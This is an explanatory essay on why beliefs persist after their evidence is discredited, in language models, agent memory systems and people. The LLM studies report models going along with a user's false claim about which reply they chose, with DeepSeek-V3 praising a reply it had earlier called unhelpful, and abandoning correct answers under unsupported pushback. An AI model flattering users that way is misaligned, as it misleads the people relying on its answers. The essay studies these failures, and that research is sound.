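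| | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Switched, all kinds of advice | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Switched after opposing advice | 39.2% | 85.0% |

Seeing its answer also raised the model's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, after adjusting for the advice. When the answer was visible and the advice was blank, the model never switched. The blank advice contained no information about the city, and the first answer was only the model's own guess, so nothing justified the extra confidence. The model's confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly when the answer was hidden and the advice was blank.

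One explanation is that the model copied the visible answer without rereading the question. To test this, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the substituted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer, so it was still considering the question. But it kept the obviously wrong answer about a quarter of the time, averaged over the different kinds of advice, so the visible text had some influence even on this easy task.

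The answer's attribution also mattered. When the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from a different language model, it switched 33.2% of the time, about the same as the 31.3% when the answer was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues see this as a drive for self-consistency. A less psychological reading is that the model reproduces a pattern in its training text, where speakers usually stand by what they have said. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, but both would make a model hold on to an answer because the conversation presents it as the model's own.

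The same model, Gemma, was too easily swayed by opposing advice. Suppose it is 75% confident in an answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By the rules of probability, its confidence should fall to about 56%, so it should keep the answer. But when its first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence an average of 2.58 times as far as it should have. At that rate, its confidence in this example would fall to about 27%, and it would switch. Supporting advice moved its confidence by nearly the right amount. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also switched less often when they could see their first answer.

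### An internal signal that follows the current answer

If a model's text can mislead, a signal inside the model might show whether it still treats an answer as right. A common method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something from the numbers a model computes while it writes. In *Not One Belief* (October 2026), Tran trained a probe to distinguish a model's right answers to trivia questions from its wrong ones. Tran then left the probe unchanged and recorded its score after the user replied.

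On 81 of 200 questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave a wrong answer and repeated it when the user asked again. The probe's score for these answers rose by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, though it should have stayed low if the probe measured truth. The score also rose, by 0.64, when the user supplied the correct answer and the model adopted it, and it fell when the user talked the model out of a right answer. The score thus rose for answers that the model kept or adopted, whether or not they were true. After users argued for wrong answers, the probe also became much worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, falling from 0.85 to 0.65 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing.

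The strong result holds mainly for Qwen2.5-7B. Tran first scored the probe on the questions it was trained on, and there the pattern appeared in all 24 combinations of model and question set. On new questions, the rise for repeated wrong answers remained in Qwen2.5-7B (0.32) and, less strongly, in Llama-3-8B (0.20). It did not persist in the other four models, and in three of them the score fell. Tran had preregistered two other hypotheses, which the results did not support, and found this pattern by exploring the data afterwards.

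The signal also did not reliably predict which wrong answers would survive in three other models after the user supplied the right one. It reflects the model's current answer, and Tran did not test whether altering the signal would change that answer.

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, ran this kind of test with a different probe. They asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". They kept wrong answers only if the model contradicted them when asked separately, for instance by giving the politician's true birthplace. They then put the wrong answer back after the original question and let the model continue writing. The models rarely retracted it, at rates ranging from 1.5% to 26%.

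These models had the facts needed to reject their answers, but a probe for truth usually did not classify the answers as wrong while the models were giving them. The probe was better at predicting whether a model would take an answer back than whether the answer was correct. Pushing the models' internal activity in the direction associated with wrong answers made them take back more than 70% of their answers, and pushing it the other way reduced the rate almost to zero. This activity therefore helps control whether a model takes an answer back.

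Part of the effect came from the model continuing to write. On one question set, Llama-3.1-8B normally stopped right after its answer in 74% of cases, which left no room for a retraction. After the push towards "wrong", it almost always continued, often by adding a fact, such as a birthplace, that could expose the mistake. But the 70% included correct answers, so the intervention made models more likely to retract without making them better at identifying when they should. Yang and Jia excluded reasoning models, which frequently retract statements as they work.

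### Told that it chose the other response

The experiments so far show models holding on to answers, while *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, March 2026) tested whether they would disown one. The study borrows from research on choice blindness, in which psychologists secretly swap the option a person chose for one they rejected, then ask the person to explain the choice. Many people don't notice the swap and defend a choice they never made.

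Wu had 15 models compare pairs of chatbot replies, choose the better one and explain why. The next message calmly congratulated the model as if it had chosen the other reply, and asked what made that reply stronger. The model's original choice and explanation were still in the conversation. Nine models almost always objected, accepting the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 first called a reply unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as focused and clear.

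In another version, the models gave only their choice, with no explanation. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the user's false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%, even though its actual choice was still visible. Acceptance also rose significantly in three other models, while six still objected almost every time. Stated reasons therefore helped some models stick to their answers, whether or not the reasons had produced those answers, because they gave the model more text that conflicted with the user's claim.

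Wu concludes that the models detect the swap by matching text, not by monitoring themselves. That may be true, but checking the record is also the sensible way to find out what one said earlier, and a person with a transcript would do the same. The 50 people in Wu's parallel experiment failed to report 91% of the swaps, but comparing them with the models is uneven because they could no longer see both replies or any record of their choice.

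Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the user correctly described the model's choice but said the other reply was much better and asked it to reconsider, the median rate of giving in across 13 models was 91.4%. Changing sides was not always a mistake, because the question had no definite right answer and the user's opinion is some evidence about which reply is more helpful. But such a high rate suggests that many of the original preferences were weakly supported.

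### Why a model can cling to an answer and also disown it

Kumaran's models kept their answers despite contrary advice, while most of Wu's models gave theirs up when the user objected. The two studies used different models and questions, which may explain some of the difference. But a single model in Kumaran's experiment showed both behaviours, so they don't require different kinds of system.

Each time someone asks a question, a model works out a new answer from its weights and everything in the conversation, without needing to look up a settled opinion. The conversation may include its earlier answer, the user's objection and any alternative the user has named. Seeing its own earlier answer makes the model more likely to repeat it, while an objection makes it more likely to change its answer, often by too much. The outcome depends on which of these influences are present and how strong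 they are. Kumaran and colleagues reproduced this behaviour with a statistical model that included both influences, and it also fitted answers to mathematics questions that had not been used to build it.

This also explains why attribution matters. Gemma stopped favouring a visible answer when the researchers attributed that answer to another model, and some of Wu's models defended a reply they had previously rejected after the user falsely attributed it to them. An answer presented as the model's own choice can influence it more than the considerations that led to the choice. But most of Wu's models rejected the false attribution when the transcript contradicted it.

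In Tran's experiments, the effect of an objection depends a lot on whether it contains a new answer. The table gives the results for the 119 questions that Qwen2.5-7B got right at first and the 81 it got wrong.

| What the user said next | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for the answer again | 5 (4%) | 0 |
| Said the answer seemed wrong, without offering another | 71 (60%) | 12 (15%) |
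| Stated a wrong answer, without criticism | 77 (65%) | 1 (1%) |
| Stated the correct answer, without criticism | 10 (8%) | 57 (70%) |

Objections that offered no new answer mostly made the model abandon right answers and rarely led it to correct ones. Undercutting evidence doesn't offer a new answer either, so a model might just repeat its answer or change it more or less at random. But Tran's users gave no reason for their objections, and a model may respond better when it learns exactly which piece of evidence has been discredited.

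Tran also took the 81 questions that the model had still answered wrongly when asked again and put them to it in a new conversation, which corrected none of the answers. The earlier answers can't have caused these errors, since the new conversation didn't contain them. The errors came from the model's weights, and measured against the never-exposed baseline, their persistence effect is zero. The repeated mistakes are not surprising, because Tran set the model to choose its most probable wording every time.

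The same approach could show why the model kept its supplier recommendation. If the model recommends the same supplier in a fresh conversation that never mentions the price, the price was not needed for the answer. If it recommends the other supplier there, but keeps its original choice after the correction, the next step is to hide that choice and ask again with the correction still visible. A switch would mean that seeing its earlier answer had kept the model from updating. If it doesn't switch, the misprinted price or the reasoning based on it may still be affecting the answer. Each version needs many runs, because a model's answers vary even when the conversation is identical.

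## Discredited claims in saved notes and training data

Asking a model again in a new conversation removes the influence of a discredited report only if the report's conclusion hasn't carried over. The conclusion can persist in saved notes or in the model's weights, often without any record of its source.

A saved note can become outdated, or it can have lacked support from the start. Suppose an assistant has noted that a user lives in Seattle, and she moves to Portland. The assistant should stop using the note to recommend restaurants, but can still use it if she asks where she lived last year. Now suppose the assistant has noted that she is allergic to penicillin, and the laboratory report behind the note turns out to belong to another patient. She may still be allergic, so the assistant should treat her allergy status as unknown and reconsider any earlier advice that relied on the note.

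Most tests of memory involve facts that changed. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a method for checking the memories of AI agents (models that carry out tasks using tools), points out that a travel recommendation may have been correct when it was made, even if the traveller later changes destination. Advice mistakenly based on another patient's report, however, was not correct even when it was given.

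### Finding an update and acting on it

*STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a fact about a user changes. Each scenario places two messages far apart in a long chat history, and the later one implies that the earlier one is out of date. Some changes concern a single fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In others, a change in one fact undermines another, as when a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg.

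The researchers asked three questions about each scenario, 1,200 in all. The first is direct, such as "Does the user still cycle to work?" The second is worded as if the old fact were still true, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third is a practical request that mentions neither message, such as one for a commuting plan for the week. In each cell below, the first percentage is for changes to a single fact, and the second is for changes that undermine another fact.

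| System | Direct question | Question assuming the old fact | Practical request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92%, 69% | 30%, 14% | 71%, 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76%, 42% | 4%, 3.5% | 39%, 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35%, 9% | 2%, 2% | 29%, 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30%, 9.5% | 0%, 0% | 11%, 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91%, 89% | 78%, 75% | 32%, 43% | 68.0% |

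Excluding the researchers' own prototype, CUPMem, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, 55.2%. It usually recognised that a fact had changed when asked directly, but applied the change less often when planning. Google has since released Gemini 4.

The researchers looked for the cause of such failures in LightMem, a memory program they ran with GPT-4o-mini. It retrieved the newer message for 77.5% of the direct questions and 67.8% of the practical requests. Even with that message available, 56% of the direct answers and 79% of the practical ones were wrong. When a new message arrived, LightMem usually found the old note it affected, but classified only 3.3% of those notes as needing an update. The old and new notes then both remained in memory, with nothing to indicate which was current.

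The very low scores on the second kind of question are harder to interpret. A statement that the user rides a bike every day is also new evidence, perhaps that the leg has healed. Some scenarios also require a bold inference. In one, a user who had got used to living in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, and the model should infer that the user has moved away. A model that kept the old note might reasonably have inferred that the user was travelling.

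These results show whether a system can connect a later message to an earlier note and act on it, as it would need to with a discredited claim. But the later message is always rebutting evidence, so no scenario tests whether a system can return to having no opinion. CUPMem can mark a fact as currently unknown, which is the right treatment for the penicillin note, but the researchers didn't test it on a claim that had never had any support.

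Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, describe a note that was wrong rather than outdated. Their agent, a small Llama model, played a text-based science game and rewrote its notes after every step. The notes placed it in the bathroom and said a metal pot held an unknown substance. The game then reported that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The agent corrected the room in its notes but kept the substance through several more rewrites, despite repeated reports that the pot was empty. The substance eventually disappeared from the notes without an explicit correction. Because each rewrite started from the previous notes, an error could persist through copying alone. The researchers picked this episode after the fact, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often.

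### Storing the reasons with the belief

One remedy is to store every belief together with the reasons for it. *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), by Jon Doyle, describes a program that does this. In 1980 Doyle renamed it a "reason maintenance system", which is more accurate because the program tracks whether a belief has support but can't check whether it is true.

The program works as follows:

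1. It stores each belief with a list of justifications. A justification names the other beliefs it needs, and it can also name beliefs that must be absent ("unless a later test was negative").
2. It labels a belief "in" if at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" if none does. A premise is in without needing support from other beliefs.
3. When someone withdraws a premise, the program labels it out and re-examines every belief that used it. A belief with another working justification stays in. Any other belief goes out, and the program then re-examines whatever rested on that one.

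Beliefs that support only each other must also go out, or a circle of them could survive after losing all outside support.

The penicillin case needs three notes:

| Note | Justification | Before | After the report is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Her laboratory report shows a penicillin allergy | Premise | In | Out |
| 2. She is allergic to penicillin | Note 1 | In | Out |
| 3. She should avoid amoxicillin, a type of penicillin | Note 2 | In | Out |

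If note 3 had a second justification, such as a bad reaction to amoxicillin last year, it would stay "in". Labelling note 2 "out" does not add a note that she has no allergy. So if the list of justifications is complete, the program handles undercutting evidence correctly and shows no persistence effect.

That condition matters, because people and models can find new reasons along the way. A student in the firefighter experiments who had worked out that hesitation costs lives would have had a second justification, and Doyle's program would have kept her belief. (Philosophers disagree about whether a reasoner has to keep track of justifications at all.)

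Most memory programs for language models don't identify which saved conclusions are affected when evidence is withdrawn. In a comparison by He and colleagues, Mem0 and Zep replace outdated facts but don't record which facts support which conclusions. Generative Agents records the evidence for its conclusions but doesn't use it to find the ones a withdrawal would affect.

### Truth maintenance for agents' notes

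In *PACMI*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) applied Doyle's idea to the notes of language-model agents. Suppose an agent notes that a hotel has rooms free, concludes from this that the hotel suits the trip, and decides to book it, but then learns that the hotel is sold out. A language model first judges which notes the news directly replaces, and PACMI marks the note about free rooms "superseded". PACMI then follows the recorded links, marking the conclusion "needs verification" and the decision "historical only". Notes that did not depend on the free rooms stay "active", even if they concern the same hotel. PACMI deletes nothing, so the agent can still answer questions about the past.

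PACMI also checks whether a user's question assumes a superseded fact. If it does, the program adds both the old and the current fact to the model's instructions.

The researchers tested PACMI on 100 cases, each with six notes, one piece of news and three questions. It answered 99% of the 300 questions correctly. The best alternative, which links related notes without tracking whether they are still valid, answered 90%. Nearly all of the difference came from questions that assumed an outdated fact, of which PACMI answered 97% correctly and the alternative 71%.

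Following links between notes, the part of PACMI that comes from truth maintenance, contributed little to this result. When the researchers turned it off, the program's errors rose from 3 to 11, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Removing the check on the user's assumptions had a much larger effect, raising errors on the 100 questions that assumed an outdated fact from 3 to 50. With only six notes per case, the model almost always had the news itself available when it answered, so it could often work out the consequences without the links. Following links may matter more with thousands of notes.

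The researchers also supplied the links themselves, and every case involved an outdated fact. PACMI's code includes another state, which blocks retrieval of anything derived from an invalid note. This state comes closest to what a discredited claim requires, but no test case used it.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, tested what happens when a model has to record what each item depends on. They simulated long chats in which an agent publishes software and other items that must first pass a check. For example, a software library passes early on, partly because it relies on a component signed with a valid security key. Much later, a notice revokes the key without mentioning the library, and the user then asks the agent to publish the library. Agents with ordinary notes published 62% of the items that failed the check because of something they depended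 on.

The researchers' program, Tether, records what each result depends on. If any of those things fails, Tether treats the result as unsettled and the agent runs the check again. This reduced the rate from 62% to 0.3%, and the agent needed 37% fewer checks than one that verified everything. But a truth maintenance system can't withdraw a belief if nobody recorded what it depended on, and the rate rose to between 9% and 22% when the chats mentioned the dependencies in different sessions from the results.

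### Removing a claim from the weights

A model's weights contain no list of justifications, so no entry can be withdrawn when a source turns out to be worthless. The model may not even connect the source with its retraction. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three openly available models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed articles, all retracted by journals at least nine months before the models' training data ended. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models answered that the articles had not been retracted.

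The models wrongly described only about 0.1% of sound articles as retracted, so they had learned something about retractions. They may also have learned more than their answers showed, because their instructions were to answer from the title and abstract, and many replied that the text gave no sign of a retraction. Thelwall did not ask whether they believed the findings, so a model that missed a retraction might still have doubted the result.

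Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan tested whether further training could make a model forget a claim in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (August 2026). They took claims from papers in a large collection of OLMo training text, including 141 claims from 91 papers that journals later retracted. They wrote several questions about each claim and split them into two sets. They trained the models to stop giving the expected answers to one set, then tested the models on both. If the training had removed the claim itself, the models should also have failed the questions in the other set.

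Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make chosen answers more likely. The first method, gradient difference, does this for answers the model should keep and the reverse for answers it should lose. The second, negative preference optimisation, makes the unwanted answers less likely than they were in the original model. The version in the table also trains on answers to keep. The table shows the percentage of answers for the retracted papers that exactly matched the expected ones after training on set 1. The last two columns show whether other knowledge was damaged.

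| Model and method | Set 1 (trained on) | Set 2 (same claims) | Claims from cited papers | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, before | 87.9 | 84.6 | 87.3 | 58.8 |
| OLMo, gradient difference | 44.6 | 78.5 | 86.3 | 58.9 |
| OLMo, preference method | 62.8 | 75.1 | 68.8 | 55.2 |
| Llama, before | 84.6 | 76.2 | 83.7 | 64.8 |
| Llama, gradient difference | 67.9 | 75.4 | 85.0 | 64.7 |
| Llama, preference method | 33.1 | 12.8 | 66.2 | 51.1 |

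Paul and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly suppress answers to particular questions and leave the underlying claim in place. Gradient difference, for example, lowered OLMo's score by 43 points on the questions used in training but by only 6 on the others. The preference method lowered Llama's score even further on set 2 than on set 1, but Llama also lost many claims it should have kept, and its general knowledge suffered. Training OLMo on set 2 with gradient difference had a similar drawback. Its score fell from 88% to 55% on set 1 and from 87% to 68% on claims from cited papers.

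A low score is also not quite the right goal, because a model that had never seen the papers should be unsure of the answers. Many of the questions offered only two answers, so 12.8% is well below what guessing would produce. Llama was giving wrong or garbled answers. The researchers had no model that had never seen the papers to compare it with. Some claims in a retracted paper may also be true, and other studies may support them. Doyle's program would keep a claim with independent support, but these methods suppress it regardless. The tests covered only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently.

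### Papers that keep citing contradicted findings

Scientists often keep citing a finding after strong evidence against it appears. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues, 2021) examined 604 articles that cited well-known psychology experiments before or after large replications contradicted them. One of the experiments, published in 1998, was on ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task. It had 67 participants and reported a very large effect of 2.05 standard deviations. A 2016 replication tested 2,141 people in 23 laboratories and found an effect of 0.04.

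The share of favourable citations to the original experiment fell from 79% before the replication to 77% afterwards. Only 18% of the articles that cited the original experiment in 2019 also cited the replication. For a 1988 experiment on whether facial expressions influence emotions, the favourable share fell from 88% to 78%. Across all the cases, 60 articles cited the original favourably while also citing the replication, and about half of them explained why.

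Some of those explanations may be good, since replications can have flaws too. The replications also provided evidence against the original findings without discrediting the original data, so continuing to cite the originals is not belief perseverance in the strict sense. It is harder to defend citing an original without mentioning its replication, as most of the articles on ego depletion did.

This literature contains many statements that ego depletion is real and far fewer mentions of the replication, so a model trained on it might learn the claim better than the correction. This is an inference, because Hardwicke and colleagues studied articles, not models. Thelwall's results are consistent with it, but he did not measure how often the training text mentioned each retraction. He suggests that models may forget the retractions, or may store them without connecting them to an article's title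 and abstract. Researchers could test the inference by training two models on the same articles, adding the missing mentions of the replication to one model's training text, and then asking both models about the original finding.

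## When persistence is a defect: the arguments from probability and epistemology

Belief that remains above the never-exposed baseline after a correction is not always a mistake. Someone may be right to keep part of a belief if they have good grounds for doubting the correction, or if they thought of a sound argument for the belief before the correction arrived. The rules of probability determine how much they should keep.

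### What the rules of probability require

Suppose a woman thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, so her belief in it is 0.5. She reads a report that is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies her odds by four, from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, so her belief should rise to 0.8.

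She then learns that somebody made the report up without regard to the truth. They would have written the same thing whether the claim was true or false, so the report is not evidence either way. The odds go back to 1 to 1, so her belief should go back to 0.5.

Learning that a trial was faked can be evidence against the drug, because a company whose drug works has less need to fake one. If companies with useless drugs fake trials twice as often as companies with working drugs, learning of a fake halves the odds that the drug works, and a probability that started at 0.5 should end at about 0.33. In most debriefing experiments, the researchers assigned the false information at random, so learning that it was false provides no such evidence.

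Now suppose the woman isn't sure about the correction. Let *g* be the probability, in her view after hearing it, that the report was genuine after all. Her belief should be 0.8 if it was genuine and 0.5 if it was not, so overall it should be the weighted average of the two:

belief = 0.8*g* + 0.5(1 − *g*) = 0.5 + 0.3*g*

The report raised her belief by 0.3, and she may keep a share *g* of that rise, or 0.3*g*. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the report was genuine, her belief should be 0.53. If it stays at 0.68, she is behaving as though the chance were 60%. The same rule holds for other starting points and strengths of evidence, provided the correction bears on the claim only by discrediting the report.

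In the first firefighter experiment, about 57% of the gap between the two groups remained after the debriefing. If doubt about the debriefing were the only justification for this, the students would have needed to think the debriefing was probably false, and none of them voiced any suspicion of it. The comparison is rough because the students estimated how firefighters would behave and did not give probabilities. The weighted average also applies to estimates if people report the average of what they would expect in each case, but nobody knows whether the students did this. The average is even harder to apply to a seven-point agreement scale, where the steps may not be equal.

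### Retracting a coloured ball

It is easier to tell whether people make an error when evidence is withdrawn if the problem has an exact right answer. *Retractions* (Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis, 2025) uses such a problem. In each round, a computer picked a "truth ball", equally likely to be yellow or blue, and put it in a box with two yellow and two blue "noise balls". Participants saw balls drawn from the box and put back, and stated the probability that the truth ball was yellow. They could see the colour of each ball but not whether it was the truth ball.

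A yellow draw has a probability of 3/5 if the truth ball is yellow and 2/5 if it is blue. One yellow draw should therefore raise belief that the truth ball is yellow from 0.5 to 0.6, and a second should raise it to about 0.69. After two draws, participants saw either a third ball or a message about an earlier ball that the computer had picked at random. If both draws were yellow, belief should return to 0.6 after either a message that one was noise or a third ball that was blue. This let the researchers compare two pieces of information that should have the same effect.

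Participants changed their beliefs about half as much after a retraction as after the equivalent new ball. Their beliefs also differed from those of people in the same position who had never seen the retracted ball. Across all versions of the experiment, 1,212 people took part, and more accurate answers improved their chances of a larger payment.

The participants are hard to excuse. Nobody has a stake in the colour of a ball, and a yellow ball doesn't invite a causal story like the ones students invented about firefighters. The earlier draws stayed on the screen, so participants didn't need to remember them. The result also held when the researchers asked for only one answer at the end of each round, so participants weren't sticking to an answer they had already given. Distrust of the experimenters would also be an odd explanation, since it would have applied equally to the new balls.

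Gonçalves and colleagues think that retractions are harder to process than direct evidence. A ball's colour is evidence by itself, but learning that a ball was noise is informative only when combined with that ball's colour. Consistent with this, participants responded more slowly to retractions, and their answers were less accurate and more variable. They did better when the retracted ball was the most recent one, because they could go back to their previous answer. Some perseverance is therefore just an error of reasoning. The experiment can't show how much of the persistence in richer settings comes from the same error, because responses to stories about fires and politicians also depend on memory and trust.

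The same researchers point out that the right response depends on how someone chose what to retract. Suppose a referee who knows which balls were noise replaces the random check. She always names a noise ball if there is one, and picks at random if there are two. After two yellow draws, she names the first. Belief should now fall to 0.67 instead of 0.6, because if the second ball had also been noise, she might have named that one. Likewise, a newspaper that reviews two articles and withdraws one has given its readers a little more reason to trust the other. A perfectly rational reader could then appear to show continued influence. This reasoning only strengthens evidence that has not been retracted, so it can't justify a belief that has lost all of its evidence.

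### Doubting the correction

Outside the laboratory, corrections come from people who may be mistaken or lying. Suppose the odds that a mayor took a bribe are even. A witness says the mayor took it, which multiplies the odds by four and raises belief from 0.5 to 0.8. A less reliable witness denies it, which halves the odds to 2 to 1, a belief of 0.67. More than half of the original rise remains, although nobody has reasoned badly. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2025), in *Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect*, treat the continued influence effect as rational when the retracting source is less credible than the original source.

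In *The rational continued influence of misinformation*, Connor Desai, Madsen and Pilditch (2020) argue more generally that researchers have been too quick to call the effect a bias. They treat the false report and its retraction as contradictory testimony and model them with a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows showing which facts affect which and a table of probabilities for each fact. The network includes the truth of the claim, the reliability of each source and the two reports. It also lets the retraction depend on the original report, since whoever issues a retraction knows what was said before. This dependence can make the retraction weaker evidence. For example, a newspaper facing a lawsuit might withdraw a story whether or not it was true.

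*Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* (Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, 2019), the conference version of the work, describes the experiment. The 101 participants read four short news stories, including one about a car accident that a police officer blamed on the driver. For some participants the same source later withdrew the claim, and for others a different source did. Participants also estimated how likely a reliable or an unreliable source would be to make each statement. When the researchers put the average estimates into the network, belief in the claim stayed above its starting point after the retraction, and the sources lost credibility instead. Participants should therefore have kept some of their belief, given their own assumptions about the sources.

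Participants' actual behaviour is less clear. They showed continued influence on the usual agreement ratings, but their direct estimates of the claim's probability fell below the level the network required. Madsen and colleagues remark that people ought to have gone on relying on the claim and did not. The baseline is also uncertain, because the paper describes the control group in one place as having read no misinformation but models it as having read one report in favour of the claim. In the journal version, Connor Desai and colleagues add that many participants accepted the assumptions that make continued influence rational, but very few could carry out the full calculation. The network therefore shows that persistence can be justified, but not that people persisted for that reason.

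In a later study, *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*, Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado (2025) built a separate network for each person. They had 200 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, read about a politician whom one prosecutor accused of taking a bribe. A second prosecutor then said that no bribery had occurred. Belief in the bribe rose by about 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100 and then returned to within 3 points of where it started, whether or not the politician belonged to the reader's party. On the whole, people revised their beliefs in the direction their own assumptions implied, but by less than those assumptions implied.

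This looks like complete recovery, but the accusation had shifted people's views so little that moderate persistence would have been hard to detect. The second prosecutor's denial was also rebutting evidence, which could have hidden some leftover influence. Sanna and colleagues cite O'Rear and Radvansky (2020), who found continued influence only among people who did not believe the correction. If that were true everywhere, distrust might explain the whole effect, but the results with the coloured balls and with the firefighter students, who accepted their debriefing, suggest that it doesn't.

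Distrust is a weak defence in debriefing experiments for another reason. If a student distrusts the researchers because they lied to her once, she has as much reason to doubt the original files as the debriefing. To justify keeping most of her belief, she would have to think it likely that the researchers told the truth at first and are lying now. But in a public controversy, the claim and the correction usually come from rival sources, and a person may have good reason to trust the source of the claim more.

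### Other evidence for the same belief

A belief can also survive because it has other support. Suppose the woman with the forged report also has independent evidence that multiplies the odds by three. With both, her odds are 12 to 1 and her belief is 0.92. After she learns of the forgery, her odds fall to 3 to 1 and her belief to 0.75. The right comparison is a similar person who has the same independent evidence but never saw the forged report. That person would also be at 0.75, so the persistence effect is zero. Comparing her belief with 0.5 would wrongly make her look stubborn, because that baseline leaves out the independent evidence.

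Anderson and colleagues accept that people with a well-supported theory may be right to distrust a challenge to it, since someone who changed their mind after every stray result would often do worse.

Research on scientists shows how hard it can be to tell good reasons from stubbornness. McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, followed 1,096 psychologists while large projects were repeating 27 well-known experiments. The psychologists first read summaries of the original results and estimated the size of each effect they read about and the probability that it was more than trivial. Between a year and eighteen months later, they read the replication results and answered again. McDiarmid then calculated how far each person's confidence should have moved, given their starting beliefs.

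The psychologists changed their beliefs substantially in the right direction, but by less than the calculation required, whether their confidence should have gone up or down. The published article, *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies* (2021), adds that they updated as much as they had predicted they would. It found no sign that they became more critical of a replication when doing so would have protected their existing views, and personal investment in a finding did not make them update less.

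These results are evidence against wishful thinking. If the psychologists had been protecting favoured findings, they should have resisted bad news more than good, and changed their minds less than they had predicted. It is harder to tell whether they made a mistake at all. The article's model specifies how far they should have changed their beliefs "if they trust the results", and a psychologist who thought a replication had departed from the original method would have had good reason to change less. McDiarmid notes that such doubts are more convincing when people raise them before they know the result. Some psychologists may also have known about other studies of the same effect. Changing less than the model specifies is also not perseverance in the strict sense, because nobody had discredited the original data.

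### Could both groups have been right?

The most plausible defence of the firefighter students is that they had thought of good reasons for their belief along the way. Anderson and colleagues concede that even worthless data might lead someone to notice a real causal mechanism or remember genuine evidence she had neglected, and that a lasting change of belief could then be appropriate.

They reply that the experiment worked equally well in both directions. Students given one set of files formed, and kept, the opposite belief from students given the other set. The true relationship between risk-taking and success can't be both more positive and more negative than the students originally thought.

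This argument shows that some of the students were wrong. After the debriefing, the two groups' average estimates were 37.3 points apart, so whatever the true figure is, the errors in the two averages must add up to at least that much. But people can reason well and still be wrong. Two juries that each hear a different half of the same trial may reach opposite verdicts, and each verdict may be reasonable given what that jury heard. Similarly, one group of students could have noticed that a timid firefighter may let someone die, and the other that a reckless one may get himself killed.

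The standard Bayesian calculation cannot show how much finding such a reason should count, because it assumes that people have already considered every argument. We can still estimate this by treating the discovery of a reason as evidence. Suppose that a student who tries to explain why risk-takers make better firefighters finds a convincing story 90% of the time if they really are better, and 80% of the time if they are not. Finding the story multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and should raise a belief from 0.5 to only 0.53. Finding an explanation is weak evidence because people can explain almost anything, whether or not it is true.

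The debriefing in the first experiment also warned the students that the researchers had assigned the direction of the relationship at random, so other students were explaining the reverse. That should have made them wonder what reasons the others had found. When Anderson later asked people to explain both possibilities before they saw any evidence, perseverance fell, which suggests that the students would have found the opposing reasons persuasive if they had thought of them. A small lasting change could therefore have been reasonable in either group, but the observed changes were much larger than this defence can easily support.

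### Harman on forgotten grounds

In *Change in View* (1986), the Princeton philosopher Gilbert Harman discusses the debriefing studies and judges belief perseverance more leniently, because human memory is limited. He contrasts two theories of when a person should give up a belief. On a foundations theory, as Feldman (1989) explains in a review of the book, people must keep track of their original justifications and drop any belief that no longer has an adequate one. On a coherence theory, they may keep a belief until they positively think that their reasons for it are no good.

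Harman prefers the coherence theory because hardly anyone could follow the foundations theory. Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia don't remember where they learned it. The foundations theory would require them to stop believing it, along with most of what they know. Harman also thinks they shouldn't try to remember their sources, because this would clutter their minds with information they don't need. Godden (2012), in *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm*, takes Harman's argument to imply that belief perseverance is rational.

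The argument is persuasive in some cases. Suppose a man formed a low opinion of a restaurant from a news report ten years ago and has since forgotten the report. Today he reads that the newspaper has withdrawn it. He doesn't connect the retraction with his opinion, so it doesn't occur to him that his reasons are bad, and he goes on avoiding the restaurant. This is a persistence effect, since he wouldn't hold the opinion without the report, but it is hard to say what he should have done differently.

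Participants in a laboratory have much less excuse for forgetting their evidence, since they saw it a few minutes earlier and learned in the debriefing exactly what was wrong with it. Godden therefore argues that perseverance after a debriefing is irrational even on a coherence theory, because people leave the debriefing with the kind of belief about their reasons that is decisive under that theory. This seems right about a student who rated herself highly only because of a false score, but less clearly right about the firefighter students, who said that the relationship seemed correct to them whatever the status of the files. They thought the files were no good, but they did not think the files were their reasons. Under Harman's rule they could then keep the belief. In general, the rule lets people keep more of their beliefs the less attention they pay to where those beliefs come from.

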